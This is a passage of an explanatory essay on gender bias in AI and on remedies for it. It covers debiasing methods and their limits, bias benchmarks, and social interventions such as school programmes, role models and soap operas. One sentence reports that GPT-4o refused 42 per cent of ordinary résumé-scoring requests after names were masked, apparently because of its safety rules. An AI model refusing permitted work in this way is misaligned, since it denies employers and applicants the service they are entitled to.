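These experiments establish that AI output can influence people, often without their noticing. A claim about society also depends on how long the influence lasts. Suppose that each week's exposure shifts a person's beliefs by an amount s, and that a fraction r of any shift survives until the following week. With steady exposure, the total shift settles at

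$$\frac{s}{1-r}$$

If each week's exposure shifts a person's bias by one point and only a tenth of the accumulated shift survives to the next week, the total never exceeds about 1.1 points. If nine-tenths survives, the total approaches 10 points. Most of the experiments measured something like the initial shift and revealed little about how much of it lasts. Vlasceanu and Amodio suggest that the effects of repeated exposure may accumulate, and the steady drift within a single session of the experiment with sad and happy faces fits that idea. But Glickman and Sharot say that nobody yet knows whether the bias lasts.

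Baumler and Daumé cite studies on reducing prejudice in which examples that contradict a stereotype changed people's implicit biases for a short time, but lasting change proved difficult. If beliefs about women and men are that stable, seeing a few pictures, whether biased or balanced, will probably have little permanent effect. Children may be easier to influence, and Glickman and Sharot single them out as a particular concern, but all of the participants described here were students or other adults.

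The effect on society also depends on what AI output replaces. A teenager who reads an AI-written script instead of watching a film may see slightly more women, because the AI-written media that Kazemi and colleagues tested had a somewhat smaller share of men than film and television casts do. The control groups in these experiments looked at apples or abstract patterns, so the experiments can't show whether AI is worse than the media people already use.

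The belief that men are more competent faded in the American polls described earlier even though the media were heavily male, so such media don't prevent all change. Beliefs might have changed faster with different films and books, but an hour-long experiment can't measure that.

The case for entrenchment is stronger in hiring because it doesn't require a lasting change of belief. If recruiters follow a biased tool each time they use it, the bias affects applicants for as long as the employer keeps the tool. The recruiters' decisions also enter the company's records, and a later model trained on those records would learn the tool's bias as if it were human judgment. Wilson and colleagues' results make it plausible that recruiters follow racially biased tools. Nobody has yet shown this on the same scale for gender, or tested whether a new model trained on such records learns the bias.

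## Whether technical repair works without social change

If people follow biased tools, one remedy is debiasing, which means changing a model's data, training, instructions or internal workings to reduce its stereotypes. Some critics, like the artist Beyza Doğuç, think society has to change first. Bolukbasi and colleagues responded to this objection in 2016, saying that less biased software might slightly reduce bias in society, and that software should at the very least not make it worse.

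### Swapping genders in the training data

The earliest place to intervene is the training data. A developer can run a program that copies every sentence and swaps the gendered words in the copy, so that "the nurse said she was tired" also appears as "the nurse said he was tired". If the original text has 70 female nurses and 30 male nurses, the copy has 30 female and 70 male. The combined text has 100 of each, so a model trained on it has no statistical basis for using "she" more often than "he" for nurses.

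The program needs a list of words to swap, including names, and some swaps make the text false. "She gave birth in March" becomes "He gave birth in March," and a history of women's suffrage ends up describing events that never happened. A developer therefore has to decide which links between gender and other things are facts to keep. In Hindi, which uses the same pronouns for women and men, the program would have to change verb forms and adjectives instead.

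Developers also find it hard to predict how much a change to the data will alter the finished model. In *Position*, a June 2026 paper on the science of AI training, Biderman, Khan and colleagues complain that engineers work by trial and error, resampling or reweighting their data, training a model and then measuring the result. They also cite evidence that bias from pre-training persists through later training. They suggest that developers could watch for emerging bias and rebalance the data during training.

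### Removing gender from word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues edited the lists of numbers that a program had learned from text, without changing the text itself. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and in each pair subtracted one word's list from the other's. The ten differences weren't identical, partly because words like "man" have other uses, but a single direction accounted for most of the variation among them. They treated this direction, g, as the gender direction.

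They then had to decide which words ought to have a gender. From dictionary definitions they picked 218, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", and a classifier extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million words and phrases. They treated all the others as neutral and removed the gender component from each neutral word w:

$$w' = \frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

The product w · g measures how far the word extends along the gender direction. Subtracting (w · g)g removes that part, and the division restores the arrow's length to 1. In the earlier invented example, "nurse" was (0.60, 0.80), with a similarity of 0.96 to "she" and 0.80 to "he". The direction from "he" to "she" is about (−0.45, 0.89), and "nurse" extends 0.45 along it. Removing that part leaves (0.80, 0.40), which becomes (0.89, 0.45) at length 1. The new "nurse" has a similarity of 0.98 to both pronouns.

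The last step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that both were equally close to every neutral word, including "babysit". But "grandfather" is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", and the adjustment erases that useful difference.

The repair worked by the researchers' own measures. The share of stereotyped analogies among the top 150 fell from 19 to 6 per cent. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the repaired one with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word meaning hardly changed.

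Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that the repair had missed much of the gender bias. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 most towards "she", and had a program sort the repaired versions into two clusters by similarity alone. The clusters matched the words' original leaning 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before the repair. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words predicted the original leaning of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy, down from 98.3 per cent before the repair.

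The stereotypes remained because most pairs of words stayed about as close to each other as before. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens résumés could learn to mark down that whole group of words without using a pronoun. Gonen and Goldberg found the same problem in a method that tries to confine gender to one number in each word's list during training.

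Some of the remaining closeness reflects real similarity rather than prejudice. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, and an embedding that separated them would represent the words' meanings less accurately. The social objection is partly right here, because as long as women do most of the caring jobs, the words for those jobs will share contexts with one another and with words about women. Removing a single direction from the embedding can't undo that.

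### What post-training leaves in place

Chatbot developers mostly rely on post-training, which changes how a model answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 did very well on direct tests of bias. When a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two people, the model correctly said so 98 per cent of the time. In an earlier experiment they cite, it overwhelmingly rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

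They then adapted the Implicit Association Test. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two words, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the formula for the score:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)}+\frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)}-1$$

Here a and b are the two groups, and N(a, X_a) is the number of words stereotypically linked to group a that the model paired with a. In one reply, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means every word was paired stereotypically. All eight models in the study linked boys with science.

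Like the choice between Mr X and Ms X, this test doesn't show how a model would treat two real people. Bai and colleagues therefore also tested models on small decisions. A model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Seven of the eight models tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across the study's 21 stereotypes, which also covered race, religion and health, bias was weaker in decisions than in word associations.

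Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and many newer ones write out their reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 of the stereotypes with and without this step:

| Model family | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
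| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The link between women's names and family was among the associations that weakened most. The GPT row compares two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the drop in that row. Claude Opus 4.1 was the same model in both conditions, which makes its result more convincing. Reasoning did not reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone of the word "cause", which suggests that it didn't weaken learned associations in general. It may instead have let some models apply what they learned about stereotypes in post-training.

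Post-training can also change how often women appear without changing which jobs they appear in most. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) had ten models write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations and inferred the main character's gender from the name. Women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only five. But the order of the jobs, from most female to most male, followed human stereotypes. For GPT-4o mini, about 84 per cent of all pairs of jobs were in the same order as in people's ratings.

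Post-training can make a model portray many more women while leaving most of the gap between jobs in place. Suppose, as an invented example, that women are 90 per cent of the nurses a model describes, 40 per cent of the lawyers and 5 per cent of the mechanics, and that post-training quadruples the odds of a woman in every job. The shares become 97, 73 and 17 per cent, and the gap between nurses and mechanics narrows only from 85 percentage points to 80.

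Chen and colleagues also found that all ten models' rankings were closer to people's ratings than to American employment figures, but the differences were small and the ratings date from 2003. The researchers attribute the extra women to post-training because GPT-2 XL, an older model without it, put men in 82 per cent of its stories. This comparison is weak evidence because GPT-2 XL also differs from the newer models in size and training data. The stage-by-stage tests of Olmo 3 described earlier are stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

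### Instructions and hidden names

An employer that rents a chatbot can't retrain it, but can give it an extra instruction or withhold information from it. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* compared these two approaches in a Japanese setting. The researchers put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names in turn. With no correction, résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with men's names.

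The instruction told the models, in Japanese, to completely ignore the candidate's name and gender and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. The gap shrank by about 0.02 points, which could be chance. Llama 3.3 70B, which had shown no clear preference before, now clearly favoured women. The team tried only one wording, but the result agrees with other research the Japanese study cites and with the American résumé experiment, where neutral instructions also failed.

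An automatic filter that replaced every name with a placeholder worked much better, removing nearly all of the advantage for women. This was partly inevitable, because the résumés in each pair differed only in the name and the filter made them identical, but it confirms that the models had responded to the name. Other details can still reveal a real applicant's gender, and the standard Japanese form includes a photograph.

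The filter also led GPT-4o to refuse 42 per cent of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because of the model's safety rules, and the researchers had to leave GPT-4o out of that comparison. An employer who installed the filter without testing it could have lost a large share of its applications.

Hiding information can't help when a user asks for a picture of a chief executive, because the request contains no gender to hide. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for such requests, the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to what users had typed. Biderman and colleagues, who describe this fix, object that it left the underlying bias intact. It did change the pictures people saw, which is a real improvement if the harm comes from the pictures. However, such a fix covers only the cases its designers thought of.

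### Short tests and realistic tasks

A repair can look successful because the test is too narrow, as happened with the word embeddings. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the short tests developers commonly use predict what a model does in ordinary writing. In one test, the model must work out whom "he" or "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. Another compares how likely the model is to follow "accountant is" with male and with female words. To test realistic use, the researchers asked models for bedtime stories, descriptions of typical customers and exercises for people learning English.

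They scored the writing in three ways, across 20 occupations held mostly by women and 20 held mostly by men. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split. Skew is the average share of men minus the average share of women. The stereotype score is the share of characters who fit the job's usual gender minus the share who don't. These invented models show how far the three can diverge:

| What the model writes | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
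|---|---|---|---|
| Half women in every job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only women in every job | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Only women in "female" jobs, only men in "male" jobs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% women in "female" jobs, 60% in "male" jobs | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

A developer who checked only the skew would approve the third model, even though it is as stereotyped as a model can be. The last row resembles the pattern Chen and colleagues found.

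The short tests were a poor guide to bias in realistic tasks. Among three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one had the least bias on all three short tests, but it had the least bias in only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and score. Picking a model at random would have done about as well. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories might still write unbalanced language exercises.

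The study undermines the common practice of citing short tests as evidence, but it covered only seven models, all now old, so it can't show that such tests never predict anything. Lum and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic both used a short question-answering test called BBQ on their early chatbots, and that Anthropic reported an improvement from one version of Claude to the next. GPT-4, which associated boys with science, scored 98 per cent on the same test.

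### What OpenAI measured in real chats

A company that runs a chatbot can test it for stereotypes using real requests from its users. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's researchers took the opening messages of ChatGPT conversations and generated answers as if the user had a typically female or male name. Another language model then judged whether each pair of answers reflected a harmful stereotype, for example by suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John.

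Answers vary by chance, so the researchers subtracted the share of answer pairs that reversed a stereotype from the share that fitted one. If 30 pairs in 10,000 fitted a stereotype and 22 reversed one, the net rate would be 0.08 per cent. The actual overall rate was below 0.1 per cent for every model. Rates were higher when users asked for a story, exceeding 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the newer models stayed under 1 per cent on every task. The answers were equally accurate and clear for both sexes.

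OpenAI also tested four models before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers. On the tasks it compared, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times as large before that step as after it. This is the best evidence here that post-training can reduce stereotyping in ordinary use. It doesn't contradict the story experiments, because Eloundou and colleagues measured whether a chatbot treats users named Mary and John differently. A model could treat them identically and still make every nurse a woman in the stories it writes for both.

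The low average may be misleading because most requests give a chatbot little opportunity to stereotype anyone, and a question about arithmetic or computer code counts as much as one about careers. The judge's ratings closely matched human ratings on gender, but it assessed one pair at a time. A salary suggestion that is 2 per cent lower for Mary may not look like a stereotype in any single pair, but the difference would add up over many users. The researchers searched separately for differences that appear only across thousands of chats, such as simpler language for one group, but human raters didn't consistently agree with the model's findings.

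Changing the name also misses any difference that arises because women and men write their requests differently. Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private, but they could apply the same method to public collections of chats. They would need to do this to assess the models of late 2026, since results for 2024 models are weak evidence about newer ones.

### Choosing a target

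Every repair needs a target, and Biderman and colleagues show that developers can't yet meet even a simple one. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to draw women in each profession as often as they appear in American employment statistics. Nobody knows what share of women the training data should contain to get that result. Matching the share in the statistics isn't enough, and no training method yet produces the chosen rate.

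Balancing the number of women and men in training images may not balance a generator's output, because of the captions described earlier. Suppose a developer collects pictures of 50 female and 50 male engineers. The captions call 30 of the women "female engineer" and 10 of the men "male engineer", and the rest just say "engineer". The plain captions then belong to 20 women and 40 men. A generator that learned these captions perfectly would draw a woman for only one in three requests for "an engineer".

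A developer can set the share of women in a model's images after training, for example with a program that adds "woman" to a random half of requests. The program must recognise requests that already determine the person's gender, or the model will produce images like the female popes criticised in the US executive order on "woke AI".

Better engineering would not settle how often an image generator should show women in a given job. If one electrician in ten is a woman, a generator that matches the workforce will include at least one woman in about 34 per cent of sets of four pictures. With an equal split, the figure is about 94 per cent. Matching the workforce gives a girl an accurate idea of the trade, but an equal split may make it easier for her to imagine joining it. Matching the workforce also requires choosing a country and a year. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended erring on the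 side of neutrality, but accepted that some applications might need to reflect the statistics.

The right target depends on the task. Someone who asks what share of electricians are women needs the true figure. An employer comparing two electricians needs a model that gives equal applications equal scores, as European law also requires, and this implies no target for the share of women. The choice between the present split and an equal one is open only for stories and pictures. A general-purpose chatbot has to handle all of these tasks. The two targets differ because women and men do different jobs, so the choice would matter less if occupational segregation declined.

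## Education, media and research as responses

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) found in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* that gender associations in written English changed as American women entered more occupations during the twentieth century. This is good evidence that social changes eventually reach models trained on a society's text. Schools, media companies and research funders might therefore reduce stereotypes in AI by changing what people believe and write. How much they can achieve depends on whether their methods work and how long the effects take to reach a model.

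### How social change reaches a model

Garg and colleagues used nine word embeddings, each trained on books and other texts from a single decade between the 1910s and the 1990s. They compared each occupation's distance from words for men with its distance from words for women:

$$\text{bias}(w) = \|w - v_{\text{men}}\| - \|w - v_{\text{women}}\|$$

Here w is the list of numbers for the occupation, and the two v's are the averages of the lists for male words such as "he" and for female words such as "she". A score of 0 means the occupation is equally close to both averages, and a negative score means it is closer to the male one. In every decade, a score of −0.05 corresponded to an occupation in which about 12 per cent of workers were women. Because that relationship held steady, a change in the scores is likely to reflect a change in who did the work. The average score was always negative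 but moved steadily towards 0 from the 1950s to the 1990s, as women's share of these jobs rose.

Descriptions of women changed too. Words for intelligence, such as "logical", became more closely associated with women, especially after the 1960s, while words for appearance showed no clear trend. The adjectives' associations changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement, though the timing doesn't prove that the movement caused the change. The old associations didn't disappear. The ten adjectives most associated with women in the 1990 embedding included "maternal", "caring" and "emotional".

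Getting more women into an occupation may also not be enough. In a newer embedding trained on Google News, people's ratings of how stereotyped each job is explained 66 per cent of the variation in gender scores, while women's actual share of the jobs explained 41 per cent. When Garg and colleagues put both into one regression, only the ratings still had a clear effect. Text seems to follow what people believe about a job more closely than who does it, which is a reason to try to change beliefs directly.

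Current language models learn from many decades of text at once, so they may lag behind society. Suppose women's share of an occupation has risen by one percentage point a year and is now 50 per cent. If the text about that occupation is 15 years old on average, and each text reflects the year it was written, the training data will show a share of 35 per cent. The lag is the yearly change multiplied by the average age of the text, so a large archive from the 1990s could matter much more than a few Victorian novels. The lag also grows while a finished model stays in use, because society keeps changing.

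AI-written text could lengthen the lag. If people wrote half of the new text about this occupation and a model stuck at 35 per cent wrote the other half, the new text would show 42.5 per cent women instead of 50. However, Olmo 3 overstated women's share of most occupations even before post-training, and text from such a model would push the average up.

### Gender lessons in Indian schools

The strongest evidence that schools can change beliefs about women and men comes from the Indian state of Haryana. *Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes* (Dhar, Jain and Jayachandran, 2022) reports a randomised trial of classroom discussions about gender equality. The programme made students' attitudes more supportive of equality by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 57th percentile. It reversed about 16 per cent of the views against equality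 that students would otherwise have held.

A longer 2021 working paper by Dhar and colleagues describes the trial, which covered 314 government schools and about 14,000 students. In 150 of the schools, the human rights organisation Breakthrough held 27 sessions of 45 minutes each over two and a half years, starting when the students were in grades 7 and 8. In one session, students listed who did which chores at home and then discussed why women and girls did most of them.

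Two years after the programme ended, the effect on attitudes was still 0.16 standard deviations. This is much better evidence of lasting change than the experiments with AI pictures provide, although it comes from a far longer intervention. The researchers had measured each student's tendency to give flattering answers before the programme began, and the effect was no larger among students who had that tendency. This suggests that the result does not simply reflect students telling the surveyors what they wanted to hear.

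Boys reported doing more housework after the programme, but girls didn't report doing less. A boy can take on a chore himself, but a girl needs her family's agreement to do fewer. The researchers also found no evidence that the programme raised girls' educational and career aspirations, which were already high. Even a programme that changes beliefs may therefore take a long time to change who does which work.

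The trial shows that a government can change adolescents' attitudes if it gives the subject regular classroom time. The students would now be in their mid-twenties and are only beginning to hire people and to write much of the text from which future models will learn, so any effect on AI would come later. It would also require such teaching on a much larger scale, because one state's schools could hardly affect a global model.

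### Female scientists in French classrooms

A much shorter intervention changed what some French girls chose to study. *How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023) evaluated one-hour visits by 56 women scientists to 98 high schools in the Paris region. The study covered 19,451 students, and the researchers randomly selected half of the classes to receive a visit.

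Among girls in the final year of the science track, the visits raised enrolment in selective STEM programmes from 11 to about 14 per cent, and in male-majority STEM programmes from 17 to about 20 per cent. Nearly all of the increase came from girls already strong in mathematics. In grade 10, two years before the final year, girls are only slightly underrepresented in science, and the visits had no detectable effect on which track students chose.

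This is a large effect for a one-hour visit, but it wouldn't bring equal numbers of women and men. Women were 26 per cent of first-year students in mathematics, physics and computer science in France. If visits to every class increased the number of women by a fifth and the number of men stayed the same, women's share would rise to about 30 per cent.

The L'Oréal Foundation runs the programme and helped fund the study, which also found that L'Oréal employees were more effective than young academic researchers. This conflict of interest is unlikely to have biased the enrolment results, because they come from a registered, randomised trial and government records.

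The visits made students less likely to believe that men are better at mathematics but, as an unwelcome side effect, more likely to agree that women dislike science and face discrimination in scientific jobs. Breda and colleagues suggest that students were trying to explain the shortage of women they had just heard about. The most effective visitors made scientific careers attractive without dwelling on that shortage. Lessons about sexism in AI could conceivably put girls off the field in the same way, though this trial didn't test that.

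*Gender Differences in AI Literacy Workshop Outcomes and Deepfake Engagement* (2026) reports that girls in Australian secondary schools were more interested in careers in AI and computer science after a workshop, and felt they better understood how developers train AI and how it can be biased. Boys' interest in such careers started higher and didn't change. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match each student's answers from before and after. Girls who say they are interested in AI may also never study it.

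### Teaching people to resist biased AI

Lessons about AI could also help people catch its mistakes, which would reduce harm even if the models stayed the same. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and students practised judging and improving a chatbot's replies. Two days later, 116 students aged 13 to 15, including 76 who had attended the workshop, solved science problems with a chatbot.

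For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to put to the chatbot, and half of the suggestions left out important information. Students who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of these incomplete questions, while the other students accepted 66.7 per cent. After accepting one, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the other students.

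The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. They didn't record students' gender or test for stereotypes. Students who learn to notice incomplete answers won't necessarily notice stereotypes, such as a complete answer in which every engineer is a man.

A warning can reduce the errors people copy from AI even faster than a lesson can. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* followed up the experiments in which people copied an AI system's mistakes about an invented disease. In one experiment with 198 people, half read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. On the samples that the system always got wrong, warned participants made errors about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the others. After the AI help stopped, the rates were about 14 and 28 per cent, respectively.

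However, the warning didn't clearly change how participants classified new, ambiguous samples. These participants could also work out the correct answer by comparing the two colours of cell themselves, whereas a recruiter who receives a biased score for a job applicant can't check it that way.

In the hiring study by Wilson and colleagues, some participants took an Implicit Association Test before they screened résumés with a biased AI system. Taking the test first made them up to 13 per cent more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotype of race and job status. All the candidates were men, so the experiment can't show whether the test would help women, and it measured choices only in that session.

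Telling people that AI wrote biased statements may do little to change whether they agree with them. Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, showed 122 Spanish speakers statements about women and men. Half came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, such as "Men suppress their feelings", and half were accurate statements written by people. When participants learned that AI had generated some of the statements, their agreement with the biased ones didn't change. The median answer was neutral either way.

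Participants didn't know which statements came from AI, so a label on each one might have had more effect. Still, the contrast with the disease experiment suggests that people need to be told that AI makes mistakes, not only that they are reading AI output. None of these experiments taught people about gender stereotypes in AI and then measured whether they made fairer decisions about women and men, though such a trial would be inexpensive.

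### What Brazilian soap operas changed

Entertainment can change behaviour on a larger scale than any of these lessons. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied the spread of Globo, the network that made most of Brazil's soap operas. The soap operas showed much smaller families than Brazilians had. According to a 2008 version of the paper, 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21 per cent had only one.

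Globo's signal reached different parts of the country in different years, so the researchers could compare births in areas that already had it with those in areas that didn't. Globo's arrival lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 6 per cent of the average, roughly the same effect as two more years of schooling. The effect was stronger among poorer women, and among women aged 35 to 44 it was 11 per cent.

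Births didn't start to fall until Globo arrived, and politics largely determined who received broadcasting licences. This makes it less likely that richer or more modern areas simply received the signal first and would have had falling birth rates anyway. The programmes themselves seem to have mattered, not just access to television. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after soap opera characters, and the birth rate fell more among women close in age to the heroines. A rival network that showed mostly imported programmes had no significant effect.

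This supports the argument for letting an image generator show more women in a trade than currently work in it, since the soap operas influenced viewers by showing smaller families than were typical. But if years of small families on screen can change how many children people have, years of stereotyped AI stories might also affect behaviour. Short laboratory experiments can't rule this out.

The comparison with AI is loose. A typical Globo soap opera had 60 to 80 million viewers, who followed the same characters, while a chatbot writes a different short story for each reader. The study also measured family size, and its census data contained nothing about beliefs. Television was only one influence on family size, since Brazil's fertility rate fell from 6.3 children per woman in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, far more than an effect of 6 per cent could explain.

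### Checking AI-made advertising

Advertisers produce much of the media that people see, and many now use AI to make it. The Unstereotype Alliance (2026), an industry group that UN Women convenes, published a playbook for advertisers in June. Its three principles are "Curate, Craft, Control", and the alliance urges marketers to have people check AI-made material. Mars led the work with partners including Diageo, Dove, Kantar and Getty Images, according to the alliance's launch statement.

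According to UN Women, only 51 per cent of marketers have people test AI-made advertising before release. The Media Leader's *Unstereotype Alliance launches AI framework for responsible advertising* traces this figure to 2025 research by the IAB, an advertising trade body. Nearly half didn't report this basic check, and the figure doesn't show how many stereotypes the others caught.

A reviewer who checks advertisements one at a time will catch an insulting image more easily than a lopsided pattern. If a company's next 20 advertisements show 18 male engineers and two female ones, each picture may look acceptable, so someone also has to count the men and women across the whole campaign. Counting takes little effort, and an advertiser can start immediately without access to the model or its training data.

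UN Women also appeals to advertisers' self-interest. It cites a study in which brands with inclusive advertising had 3.46 per cent higher short-term sales and 16.26 per cent higher long-term sales. The Unstereotype Alliance, which exists to promote such advertising, carried out the study. The figures compare brands, and successful companies may simply have more money and time for careful advertising, so the study is weak evidence that removing stereotypes will raise a company's sales by 16 per cent.

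### Who builds AI, and from which data

Women make up about 30 per cent of the world's AI workforce, a figure that Hunt attributes to the International Labour Organization. UN Women argues that this gap makes AI's bias worse. More equal access to well-paid work is a good reason to close the gap, whatever the effect on the models, but the 30 per cent figure can't show that teams with more women build less biased systems.

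The argument is plausible because people tend to test for problems they have met. A woman who has returned from maternity leave may be quicker to ask how a hiring tool treats a gap in employment. But women also grow up with stereotypes about women. Serrano and colleagues found no consistent difference between women and men in how much they agreed with the statements, though only 32 of their participants were women. Baumler and Daumé found that writers' gender did not significantly affect which stereotyped suggestions they accepted. Hiring more women without testing the system could therefore leave its stereotypes in place. Researchers could test the argument by giving the same data and task to teams with different proportions of women and then auditing the results.

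The workforce will also change slowly. If its size stayed constant, a tenth of the staff left each year and women filled half of the vacancies, women's share would rise from 30 per cent to about 38 per cent after five years and 43 per cent after ten. Women's share of new recruits would itself take years to reach half if women remain about a quarter of the students in the relevant subjects.

More text in local languages might help with problems that English tests miss, such as the heavily male casts that models wrote in Hindi and Yoruba. But the source matters as well as the amount. The Swahili model adapted with mothers' conversations was the only one to shift towards women. Collecting more Nigerian film scripts could add to the male default.

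Local research can produce results sooner by giving developers something to test their models against. Before releasing a model in a new language, a developer could run a survey like the one by Kazemi and colleagues, without waiting for a large body of new text.

Governments could fund this work or require it, but few have mentioned gender in their plans. In a 2025 UN Women study that Hunt describes, 24 of 138 countries (17 per cent) referred to gender in a national AI strategy, and only 18 included substantive measures. These counts are better evidence of governments' priorities than of outcomes, since a country can apply strong equality law to AI without mentioning gender in its strategy, or fail to act on a strategy that does.

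### Before deployment or alongside it

AI has spread faster than most of these responses could take effect. By June 2026, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, 88 per cent of British advertising and media agencies were using generative AI, according to research Hunt attributes to their trade body. By comparison, television took about two decades to go from 8 to 81 per cent of Brazilian households, and the shift Garg and colleagues measured in text about women's work took about four decades.

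A school programme that began today with 13-year-olds would reach people who start their careers in the mid-2030s. Employers and the public have already adopted AI, so society can't finish changing first. Education and media will have to work alongside deployment, and may have to work against it if AI output slows the change in what people read.

The view that society must change before AI is deployed still has some merit for particular systems. A government can hold back a tool for scoring job seekers, and waiting does little harm if the existing process is no worse. But the government would need a reason to expect that a few more years of schooling would make the tool safe. Testing the tool on real applicants would show whether it is safe sooner than waiting for the population's attitudes to change.

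The quickest responses have the least evidence on gender stereotypes. A warning takes seconds and a workshop takes two hours, but the trials measured their effects on diagnosis and science problems, and only over a few days at most. The Indian lessons changed beliefs about women and men, and the changes lasted at least two years, but the lessons took two and a half years to teach. An employer that has already bought a biased tool can't rely on warnings, workshops or lessons to protect this year's applicants, so it would have to correct the tool or stop using it.
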